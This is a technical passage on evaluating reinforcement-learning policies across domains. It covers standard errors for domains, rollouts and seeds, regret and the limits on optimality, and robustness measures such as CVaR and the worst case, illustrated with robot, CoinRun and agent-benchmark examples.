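A tester seldom knows p. For example, a manufacturer may not yet know who will buy its robot, and different buyers will use it in different places. But the tester can publish the return in each domain, so that readers can apply their own weights. Both engineers could use the same table of payload results, although they expected different loads.

This works only if the table covers the reader's conditions. For example, no weighted average of the returns on dry and wet floors can be relied on to give the return on ice. A table that varies one factor at a time also leaves out combinations of factors, and the returns at low friction and at low gravity do not determine the return when both are low.

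The domains also need descriptions that readers can connect to their own situation. A reader who wants to give more weight to levels with pits can't do so from a list of returns for 10,000 level seeds unless somebody labels the levels. Kirk and colleagues note that labelling can take significant effort. A full description of hidden games would help readers choose weights but would also let developers tune their systems to the test.

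Some decisions require a distribution over domains before there are any results. An engineer who trains with domain randomisation has to choose how often each domain appears in training, and a company that ships the same policy to every customer has to use one set of domain weights for all of them.

Readers may also be no surer of p than the tester was, but as with the payloads, they may only need to know whether it is above or below a crossover. For the spacecraft, A has the higher expected return if the chance of loose ground is below 15%, and B if it is above. Scientists who are confident that the chance is under 10% can choose A by expected return without agreeing on an exact figure. If their estimates run from 5% to 25%, the published returns are not enough to decide which policy to send.

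## How many test domains does each measure need?

A testing return needs one test domain by definition, so the tester only has to decide how many rollouts to run in it. An expected testing return over three payloads needs three domains. But a range of masses contains infinitely many domains, and CoinRun's generator can produce about four billion levels, so in these cases the tester has to estimate η_p from a sample. The estimate can then be wrong because the sample contains too many easy or hard domains, or because some rollouts go unusually well or badly.

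Suppose the tester draws m domains independently from p and runs n rollouts in each. The return of rollout j in domain i is

R_ij = η_p + a_i + e_ij

Here a_i is the difference between the policy's expected return in domain i and its average over all domains, and e_ij is the chance variation of a single rollout. Let τ be the standard deviation of a_i across domains, and σ the standard deviation of rollouts within a domain (for simplicity, the same in every domain). The overall mean contains the average of m independent domain differences, which has variance τ²/m, and the average of mn independent rollout errors, which has variance σ²/(mn). The squared standard error is therefore

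SE² = τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

With τ = 20, σ = 30 and a budget of 400 rollouts, the tester could choose any of these designs:

| Domains | Rollouts in each | τ²/m | σ²/(mn) | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 2.25 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.25 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.8 |

In the first design, the mean has a standard error of 1.5 as an estimate of that domain's own return, but 20.1 as an estimate of the population average. A million rollouts would only reduce the second figure to 20. The tester also can't estimate τ from one domain, so they couldn't tell from the results how large the error is.

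With several domains, the tester can calculate the standard error without knowing τ or σ by averaging the rollouts in each domain, taking the standard deviation of those m averages, and dividing it by √m. Treating all 400 rollouts in the 20-domain design as independent would give a standard error of about 1.8 instead of 4.7. Those 400 rollouts estimate the average only as precisely as 58 rollouts in 58 different domains would.

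One rollout per domain is the best design if new domains take no effort to prepare, as in most simulators. With a real robot, someone has to change the floor or the payload for each new domain. If preparing a domain takes as much effort as c rollouts, the best number of rollouts in each is (σ/τ)√c, which is 15 when c = 100. The effort of 2,300 rollouts is then enough for 20 domains with 15 rollouts each, which gives a standard error of 4.8. With one rollout per domain, the same effort is enough for 22 domains and gives a standard error of 7.7.

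### Fixed and random domains

Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusion covers only the values in the experiment, and random if those values represent a larger population. The term τ²/m belongs in the standard error only when the domains are random. If a company has only 20 sites and tests its robot at all of them, with 20 rollouts each, the standard error is 1.5. With the same data, it rises to 4.7 if the 20 sites are a sample from thousands of future sites.

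The psychologist Herbert Clark made this distinction prominent in the study of language with *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose an experimenter compares how fast people read nouns and verbs, using 20 of each. A statistical test that allows for differences between readers but not between words can mistake an accidental difference between the two lists for a difference between nouns and verbs. Adding readers makes this worse, because the experimenter then measures the accidental difference more precisely. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests which ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. However, tests that allowed for both sources were very conservative when one of them was small.

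The same thing can happen with robots. Suppose two policies have the same expected testing return, but the difference between them varies across domains with a standard deviation of 10. A tester runs each policy 400 times in one domain and allows only for rollout noise. If the standard error of the difference is 2.1, the tester will declare a winner whenever the difference exceeds about 4.2, which will happen about 68% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The winner will usually be the better policy in that domain, but neither policy is better on average.

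Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, argued that psychologists still make the mistake Clark described. They routinely treat participants as random, but rarely do so for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend their conclusions to apply beyond the ones they used. Reinforcement learning researchers who average over several training seeds but only a few hand-picked domains are in much the same position.

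Across Vinitsky and colleagues' eight Hopper domains, domain randomisation led training with three adversaries by an average of 38 points. If the eight domains were a random sample from a large family, that lead would have a standard error of about 305 points, calculated from the eight separate differences. However, five parts with two friction levels each allow only 32 combinations. A tester who cared about that family could test on all 32 and have no error from sampling domains.

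### Testing policies on the same domains

If two policies face different samples of domains, one may score higher because it drew easier domains. Testing both on the same sample removes the variation that affects them equally. The squared standard error of the difference becomes

τ_D²/m + 2σ²/(mn), where τ_D² = τ_A² + τ_B² − 2ρτ_Aτ_B

Here τ_A and τ_B describe how much each policy's return varies across domains, and ρ is the correlation between the two policies' returns.

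Suppose τ_A and τ_B are both 20 and ρ is 0.875, so τ_D is 10. With 20 shared domains and 20 rollouts per policy in each, the standard error of the difference is 3.1. With a separate sample of 20 domains for each policy, it is 6.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% level, the tester needs about 15 shared domains, or about 70 separate ones for each policy.

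*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for language models, with both models answering the same questions. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because scores are likely to be positively correlated even across unrelated models.

Testing two policies on the same domains can help only a little when the domains affect them differently. In the payload example, the correlation between A's and B's returns is almost 1 because both do worst with heavy loads, but A's return drops so much further that sharing domains reduces the variance due to domains by only 27%. Between the two Hopper methods, the correlation was about −0.83, so sharing domains would increase this variance by about 10% compared with drawing separate samples. Sharing domains helps least when policies do well in different domains, which is also when a single-domain test is most likely to disagree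 with the average.

### Variation between training seeds

So far the policies have been fixed. A claim that one algorithm generalises better than another also covers policies that the algorithms would produce from other training seeds, so the seeds become a random factor as well. With s seeds, each tested on the same m domains, the squared standard error of an algorithm's mean is

SE² = τ²/m + ω²/s + κ²/(sm) + σ²/(smn)

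Here ω measures how much the policies differ in average performance, and κ measures how much the differences between them vary from domain to domain. The τ in this formula covers only the difficulty that all the policies share.

Suppose ω is 15 and κ is zero. Testing one policy once in each of 400 domains gives a standard error of 1.8 for that policy but 15.1 for the algorithm. Testing ten policies once in each of 40 domains takes the same number of rollouts and reduces the algorithm's standard error to 5.9. With ten policies, that standard error cannot fall below 4.7, however many test domains are used.

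Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these sources of variation separately. He trained agents with and without memory to find and pick up a ball in a small grid world, using the same 30 seeds for both. He tested every final policy on 64 maps it had not trained on, then repeated the test three times. Because the policy and the maps stayed the same, any difference between repetitions was evaluation noise.

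About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rate on those maps. A claim about new maps must also account for how much the gap varies from map to map. Reveron-Fonseca also examined a common yes/no measure of whether an agent's success rate had reached a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in this measure, and detecting a gap of the same size with it would take about a hundred seeds. An agent near the threshold can pass or fail by luck, and the yes/no result doesn't show how near it was. These figures come from one task and two small networks, so other tasks may need more or fewer seeds.

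The number of seeds rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. Without pairing, each method needs about

s = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω²/δ²

seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, if the tests themselves add little noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning applied to already trained models, works this out for a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs 99.

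Few researchers train that many policies. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 per method, and their Walker2d returns at a domain spread of 0.2 had a standard deviation of about 450 points. With that much variation, 12 seeds per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 510 points, more than twice the 243.5 points they observed. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) includes a check of its seed counts, based on 20 seeds in each of eight environments. With three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so it was unclear how the methods ranked. The average confidence interval was about four times as wide with two seeds as with five, and it narrowed more slowly beyond five. The benchmark's main results use ten seeds.

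### Training levels and test levels in CoinRun

Unlike the number of training domains, the number of test domains doesn't affect how good the policy is, only how accurately the tester measures it. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training domains and kept the number of test domains large. They trained every agent for 256 million steps, regardless of training set size, and compared a three-layer network with a deeper one. The table gives mean success rates over five seeds, in per cent.

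| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, test | Deeper, training | Deeper, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the three-layer network's generalisation gap shrank from 32.7 points to 1.7. About a third of this reduction came from lower training scores, presumably because the network could no longer memorise so many levels. The deeper network's gap had fallen to 1.8 points by 4,000 levels.

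The standard error for a single policy with a 67% success rate is about half a percentage point over the 10,000 test episodes. The three-layer policies trained on 100 levels varied more than this across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.09 points, so most of the variation came from training and extra test levels would have made little difference.

Cobbe and colleagues generated a new training set for each seed in this experiment, so the variation across seeds includes the effect of which levels an agent trained on. When they compared network designs on 500 training levels, they used the same 500 for every seed, so the error bars don't show how the comparison might change with a different 500.

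The number of training levels needed varies by task. In randomly generated mazes, the deeper network with added memory still had a gap of nearly 12 points at 16,000 levels, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000. Zhang and colleagues found that a simulated arm throwing a ball into a randomly placed box generalised well after training with as few as five seeds for the box's position. When there were five boxes and the arm had to hit a specified one, it still overfitted with 100 seeds.

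### Tasks and attempts for language-model agents

Tests of language-model agents have the same structure, with tasks as the domains and attempts as the rollouts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same two-term formula for an agent's average success rate. They point out that repeated attempts can make the average on the benchmark's tasks as precise as the tester likes, but do not remove the uncertainty about other tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. Repeated attempts and a correct standard error do not remove the bias from a benchmark with too many easy tasks.

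*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the variation between attempts using 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, from three models in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model act). An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula for training seeds gives nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain, and those runs would establish the gain only on the benchmark's own tasks.

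Whether to add tasks or attempts depends partly on the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, τ²/(τ² + σ²). *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a measure of reliability. For the robot with τ = 20 and σ = 30 it is 0.31, so extra rollouts in the same domains can remove at most 69% of the variance of the average. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and the intraclass correlation is one third. Answering each question twice then reduces the variance of the average by a third, and further answers can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds.

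Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models with 80% probability takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. His example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, which halves the variance of the difference, but he appears to have made an arithmetic error and reduced it by only a third. The corrected answer is about 727, so his recommendation is more than enough for this example.

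All these counts assume independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for such clusters in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

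The number of independent draws in a test depends on the claim. Milletarì and Kundu group tasks into scenarios, such as a simulated shop or hospital with its own tools. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks in each of five scenarios. That gives 500 independent draws for a claim about new tasks in those same scenarios, but only five for a claim about how the agent would do in other businesses. For the second claim, a sixth scenario would probably add more evidence than another 100 tasks in one of the first five.

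## Can one policy be the best available in every test domain?

Suppose a prize lies behind the left door in one domain and behind the right door in another. The two domains are equally likely, and the agent gets one try and can't tell which domain it is in. A policy that always goes left returns 1 if the prize is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. A policy that goes left with probability q returns q or 1 − q, so its average is

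½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

whatever q is. A test in one domain could make "always left" look perfect or useless, but on average every policy does equally well.

One half is the highest average that any policy can reach here, yet an agent that knew the domain would get 1 every time. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, define a standard for each of these comparisons. Let π*_p be the policy with the highest expected testing return, and π*_Θ the policy with the highest return in domain Θ. For a small tolerance ε, a policy π is near-optimal "in expectation" if

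η_p(π*_p) − η_p(π) ≤ ε

and near-optimal "in instance" if

E[η_Θ(π*_Θ) − η_Θ(π)] ≤ ε, with Θ drawn from p.

The standard in expectation compares a policy with the single policy that does best on average over the whole distribution, while the standard in instance compares it, in each domain, with the best policy for that domain. In the two-door example, every policy is optimal in expectation but falls at least one half short of optimal in instance.

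The difference η_Θ(π*_Θ) − η_Θ(π) is the policy's regret in domain Θ. The "in instance" standard limits only the average regret, despite its name. A policy with an average regret of 0.01 can still have a regret of 1 in a domain that has probability 0.01. Chapman and colleagues set a stricter target, a return within ε of the best in every test context.

### Opposed optimal actions

Ye and colleagues prove that the standard in instance can be out of reach, using what amounts to a row of M doors. The agent makes one decision. In domain i, action i earns 1 and every other action earns nothing. If domain i has probability p_i and the policy picks action i with probability q_i, its average return is

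Σ p_i q_i ≤ max p_i

because the q_i add up to one. A specialist would earn 1 in each domain, so the average regret is at least 1 − max p_i. With ten equally likely doors, that is 0.9. If there are two doors and the prize is on the left 90% of the time, "always left" has an average regret of only 0.1, but it still returns zero whenever the prize is on the right.

More training can't remove this regret, since even an agent that knows every p_i has to pick a door without knowing where the prize is. But the proof applies only to families of domains that require opposite actions and look the same to the agent. If the agent could read a sign showing where the prize was, following the sign would be the best policy in both domains. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that the two standards coincide whenever the policy can observe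 which domain it is in. They also coincide if one policy dominates all the others.

The standard in expectation is easier to reach. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that samples training domains from p, learns a model of each, and repeatedly picks the policy with the highest average predicted return. The predictions include a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. If returns lie between 0 and 1, it finds a policy within ε of the best average, with a probability of at least two thirds, from a number of training domains proportional to

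log N / ε²

Here N is the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class is close to at least one of them. For policies with d adjustable parameters, log N is roughly proportional to d under some smoothness conditions, so doubling the number of parameters requires about twice as many training domains. Halving ε requires about four times as many. Ye and colleagues point out that requirements in supervised learning grow in the same way. The formula leaves out a constant, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how many domains a particular robot needs. It also assumes that the test domains come from the same distribution as the training domains.

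### Practice in the test domain

An agent that can play the two-door game repeatedly, with the prize always in the same place, needs only one guess to find out where it is. Its expected regret is one half in the first episode and zero afterwards. Over K episodes in one test domain, the total regret is

Reg_K = E[ Σ (η_Θ(π*_Θ) − η_Θ(π_k)) ], summed over k = 1 to K

where π_k is the policy the agent uses in episode k. For the doors this is ½ for any K, so the average over ten episodes is 0.05 per episode. The score now belongs to a learning procedure rather than a fixed policy, as it did in Whiteson and colleagues' competition.

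An agent usually can't identify its domain from one episode, so it might benefit from knowing in advance which domains are likely. Ye and colleagues prove that in some cases this knowledge hardly matters in the long run. The agent keeps gathering evidence through practice, while the information in p is fixed. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, each with an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. As K grows without limit, the best possible algorithm that knows p exactly still has at least one sixteenth of the regret of a standard algorithm that doesn't know p. This holds for every p that gives a positive, continuous density to all combinations of average rewards, even if p is concentrated around a few of them. Ye and colleagues suspect that the true ratio could be close to one.

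The result doesn't apply to a small number of test episodes. For a fixed number of test episodes, K, Ye and colleagues propose collecting a small set of policies during training that covers most domains, and recording the return each policy should earn. In the test domain, the agent plays the policy with the highest recorded return and drops it if its actual returns don't match the record. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most √(CK), where C is the smallest number of domains whose combined probability is above roughly 1 − 1/√K. The usual limit without prior training is √(SAHK), for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. With 100 states, ten actions, 20 steps and 20 possible domains, prior training would lower the limit by a factor of about 32. Both limits are guaranteed upper bounds, so the actual reduction in regret could be larger or smaller.

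### A shared best policy that is hard to find

Even if one policy is best in every domain, training may not find it. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies domains with the same states, actions and transitions but slightly different rewards. One policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, and a simple algorithm can solve any single domain quickly.

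They prove that finding a policy with a good average can nevertheless take a number of queries proportional to the smaller of A^H and 2^d, where d is now the number of features that describe each state and action. A query is a request to the simulator for an action's outcome. With four actions (A), 50 steps (H) and 100 features (d), both numbers are about 10^30. An average counts as good if it falls short of the best linear policy's average by no more than a quarter of the maximum possible return. The proof uses a tree of decisions in which the small differences in reward make the shared policy hard to find among all the possible paths. Solving one domain gives the agent an optimal path there, but that path may do badly in other domains.

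This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues' formula, which counts training domains, not the work done in each. The number of episodes their algorithm needs per domain may grow with the square of the number of states, and a tree with 50 levels of decisions has an enormous number of states.

The search becomes manageable if the shared policy is near-optimal from every state, not just from the start. If transitions are also deterministic and the same in every domain, Malik and colleagues' algorithm can choose one action at a time. At each step it tries every action in a sample of domains, estimates the best return still available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. With four actions and 50 steps, about 2.2 million sampled domains per step are enough to get within 0.1 of the best average with 95% confidence, assuming the shared policy is exactly optimal and the estimates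 are exact. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting and say their positive result is far from conclusive.

### Uncertainty after limited training

An agent may also have all the information it needs but not have learned how to use it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can follow a picture of a map that shows where they are, or look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy there. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better on average in new zoos.

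After limited training, many possible environments fit everything the agent has seen. In the zoo, they correspond to different ways of reading an unfamiliar map. Ghosh and colleagues treat each test episode as if someone drew one of these environments at random, using probabilities based on the training evidence, and did not tell the agent which. They call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. If the agent's probabilities before training were right, a policy's expected return in this process equals its expected return at test time. Although the map shows where the otters are, the robot is then in much the same position as an agent facing the two doors. But its uncertainty, unlike the uncertainty about the doors, shrinks as it trains in more zoos.

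#### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent has to name the item in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right or has used 20 guesses. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess for the rest of the episode. Two modified agents did as well as DQN in training and better on the test pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of probability.

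Suppose that, given the training evidence, a new picture has three possible labels with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that always repeats the likeliest label has an expected return of 0.3 × (−20) = −6. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely has an expected return of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.4, which is the best possible average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an expected return of about −1.6. A specialist that knew the label would have a return of zero, so even the best policy without that knowledge has an average regret of 0.4.

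#### Optimal in almost every domain

A policy can be optimal in nearly every domain and still have a poor average. In another of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses at each step between "stay", which gives no reward, and "switch". Suppose, for illustration, that switching gives a reward of 1 in 99% of domains and −199 in the rest. "Always switch" is optimal in 99% of domains, but its average reward per step is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1. Choosing at random averages −0.5, and "always stay" averages zero. A test on one randomly chosen domain would have a 99% chance of giving "always switch" the highest possible score.

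The best policy on average may also take actions that are suboptimal in every domain. If a third door always hid a prize worth 0.7, this policy would always choose it, though a specialist in either domain never would. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so combining the actions that specialists choose does not always produce the best policy on average.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method, LEEP, on four Procgen games. LEEP trains four policies on different random samples of the 200 training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these to add up to one, so it tends to act more randomly where the four disagree. Averaged over five seeds, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in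 BigFish. With only 50 Maze training levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble of policies without the penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP. These results fit the theory. However, LEEP is, as they acknowledge, only a crude approximation to the best policy under uncertainty, so the results don't show how much of PPO's poor performance was due to ignoring that uncertainty.

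### Poor policies and missing information

A low score in one domain may mean that the policy is poor, or that it lacked information it would have needed to do better there. Averaged over the test distribution, the regret has two parts:

E[η_Θ(π*_Θ)] − η_p(π) = { E[η_Θ(π*_Θ)] − η_p(π*_p) } + { η_p(π*_p) − η_p(π) }

The difference in the first pair of braces is the regret that even the best all-round policy would have, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call irreducible. The difference in the second pair is how far the tested policy falls short of that policy. Better training could in principle correct this shortfall.

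Suppose a robot can't sense whether the floor is dry or wet, and both are equally likely.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist for each floor | 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
| Best all-round policy | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Policy under test | 900 | 500 | 700 |

The tested policy's average regret is 250, of which 150 comes from not knowing which floor it is on and 100 from the policy itself. On the wet floor, it scores 400 points less than the specialist and 300 less than the all-round policy. A tester who saw only the wet-floor results would overestimate the all-round policy's average advantage, because the tested policy beats it by 100 points on dry floors.

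To estimate the best returns, a tester can train a specialist in each domain and an all-round policy on the whole distribution, with the same sensors and memory as the policy under test. A specialist's return may underestimate the best return in its domain, since Bono and colleagues found that agents trained in the test domain sometimes do worse than agents trained elsewhere. The tester should therefore use the highest return that any available policy reaches in that domain. If the all-round policy is poorly trained, the tester will attribute too much of the regret to missing information.

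Training a second all-round agent that can observe the domain, for example whether the floor is wet, helps to show how much of the regret comes from missing information. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) built a library of simulated tasks in which the experimenter sets properties such as friction, gravity and mass and chooses whether the agent can observe them. They found that observing these properties helped agents generalise, but that varying them could make even simple tasks much harder to learn. An all-round agent may therefore do worse than the specialists even when it has the information.

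According to *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that observes the context can learn to act optimally in every environment instead of only on average. If this informed agent matches the specialists, the original agent probably lacked information. If it still does much worse, training is a more likely cause, although the network may also fail to use the context.

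High regret is therefore an unreliable guide to where more training would help. With ten equally likely doors, every policy has an average regret of at least 0.9, and no amount of training can lower that minimum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes how training methods that select the levels with the highest regret may keep presenting levels where the agent already does as well as its observations allow, even though it could still improve on others.

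If a large regret would be unacceptable and the agent can't practise in the test domain, Ye and colleagues recommend finding a training environment close to the target instead of training on a diverse set and hoping the policy generalises. A company with one known site can follow this advice. A manufacturer that doesn't know where its robots will work can't, but it could add a sensor that detects wet floors, which would raise the best possible average in the example from 800 to 950.

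## What does an average over domains hide?

A robot's average return over many floors can rise even if the robot now fails completely on some of them. Suppose 1% of floors are icy, and a new policy gets a return of zero on ice where the old one got 900. This lowers the average by 9 points, but a gain of 9.1 points on every other floor makes up for it. The owner of a large fleet might accept that, but a customer whose only robot works on an icy floor gets none of the gain.

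### Minimum, quantile and CVaR

Suppose a tester has two policies and ten equally likely floors, numbered from the most slippery to the least. The returns are invented.

| Floor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 0 | 600 | 850 | 900 | 900 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Policy B | 400 | 500 | 650 | 700 | 700 | 750 | 800 | 800 | 850 | 850 |

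The minimum, or worst case, is the lowest expected return in any domain of the set. The α-quantile is the lowest return r such that domains with a return of r or less have a total probability of at least α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of the domains.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 800 | 700 |
| 20% quantile | 600 | 500 |
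| CVaR, worst 20% | 300 | 450 |
| Minimum | 0 | 400 |

A has the higher quantile although it fails on floor 1, because the quantile depends only on the return at the cutoff. It would still be 600 if A returned 599 on floor 1. CVaR includes the failure, and it equals the minimum when α is 10% and the average when α is 100%. The ranking can therefore depend on α. B leads by 517 to 483 over the worst 30% of floors, but A leads by 588 to 563 over the worst 40%. If the fraction ends partway through a domain, CVaR counts only the part of that domain's probability that falls within the fraction. A's CVaR over the worst 25% is therefore (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 600 + 0.05 × 850) / 0.25 = 410.

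CVaR is also the lowest average that a limited change in the test distribution can produce:

CVaR_α(π) = min η_q(π), over all distributions q with q(Θ) ≤ p(Θ)/α in every domain

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses this form for single trajectories, but it works the same way for domains. With α = 0.2, q can make each floor up to five times as likely, so the average is lowest when q puts half the probability on each of the two worst floors, which gives 300 for A. A tester who doubts the equal weights, but is sure that no floor is more than five times as common as they imply, can therefore count on an average of at least 300 from A and 450 from B.

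### Training for the average, the minimum or the worst fraction

Where domain randomisation maximises the average return, a robust Markov decision process maximises the minimum:

max over π of [ min over Θ in U of η_Θ(π) ]

The uncertainty set U contains every domain the designer wants to allow for. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, introduced these processes in 2005. In their version, the transition probabilities can change at every time step to whatever is worst for the policy. For example, a robot could become heavy each time it lifted a foot and light each time it landed.

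Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) point out in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* that engineers usually want robustness to domains that stay fixed for a whole episode, as in the formula above, rather than to domains that can change at every step. For policies that respond only to the current state, the two problems have the same solution if the worst transition can differ independently for each state and action. A robot's mass does not meet this condition because it is the same in every state, so preparing for changes at every step may make a policy more cautious than it needs to be.

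In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) optimised CVaR across domains, describing it as a softer version of maximising the minimum. In each round, the program draws a set of domains, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε of the rollouts. With 200 domains and ε = 0.1, it would learn from 20 rollouts. Small values of ε made training unstable at the start, so they used every rollout for the first few rounds and then lowered ε. The resulting policy kept a one-legged robot upright at torso masses where policies trained at a single mass fell over.

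Their formula ranks domains by expected return, but their program ranks single rollouts, so it also selects rollouts that went badly by chance. Suppose one policy always falls on one floor in ten and never on the others, while another falls in 10% of episodes on every floor. If a fall returns zero and a completed walk returns 1,000, the worst tenth of rollouts averages zero for both policies. The first policy also averages zero over the worst tenth of floors, but the second averages 900.

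### Five methods scored by worst case and by average

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) scored the same trained policies by both measures. Their Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite contains six simulated control tasks, and they published scores for five. Each test varied three parameters, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass, over a uniform grid. They trained ten policies per method, each from its own seed, and ran each policy for five episodes in every domain of the grid.

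The simplest method, TD3, is a standard algorithm trained only at the default settings. The others build on it, and one of them adds domain randomisation. M2TD3 trains an adversary to find the parameters with the lowest estimated return. The adversary in RARL pushes parts of the robot's body, and the one in NR-MDP mixes its own commands with the robot's.

The suite rescales the scores so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on each task. These are the worst-case scores, with standard deviations over seeds:

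| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.34 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.21 | 0.00 ± 2.27 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.27 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.65 | 1.00 ± 3.32 | 1.00 ± 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.44 ± 0.30 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.44 ± 2.94 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.33 |
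| NR-MDP | −0.25 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.24 | −0.31 ± 0.40 | −2.22 ± 1.51 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.58 |

And these are the averages over the grid:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.49 | 0.00 ± 0.22 | 0.00 ± 0.83 | 0.00 ± 1.36 | 0.00 ± 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.65 ± 0.05 | 2.31 ± 0.27 | 2.08 ± 0.49 | 1.15 ± 2.47 | 1.22 ± 0.34 | 1.68 |
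| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 1.00 ± 0.55 | 1.00 ± 1.43 | 1.00 ± 0.65 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.69 ± 0.13 | −1.30 ± 0.54 | −0.99 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 1.92 | −0.35 ± 0.83 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | 0.44 ± 0.03 | −0.58 ± 0.17 | −0.85 ± 0.00 | −0.83 ± 0.24 | −1.08 ± 0.01 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation has the best average on all five tasks, but M2TD3 has the best worst case on every task except HalfCheetah. The ranking of the two methods therefore reverses on four tasks, though Ant is the only one where both differences exceed the larger of the two standard deviations. On Ant, domain randomisation's raw score averages 7,501 and M2TD3's averages 5,577, but their worst cases are 20 and 2,323 respectively. On Humanoid, the standard deviations are larger than every difference between the two methods, so the results are weak evidence for either ranking.

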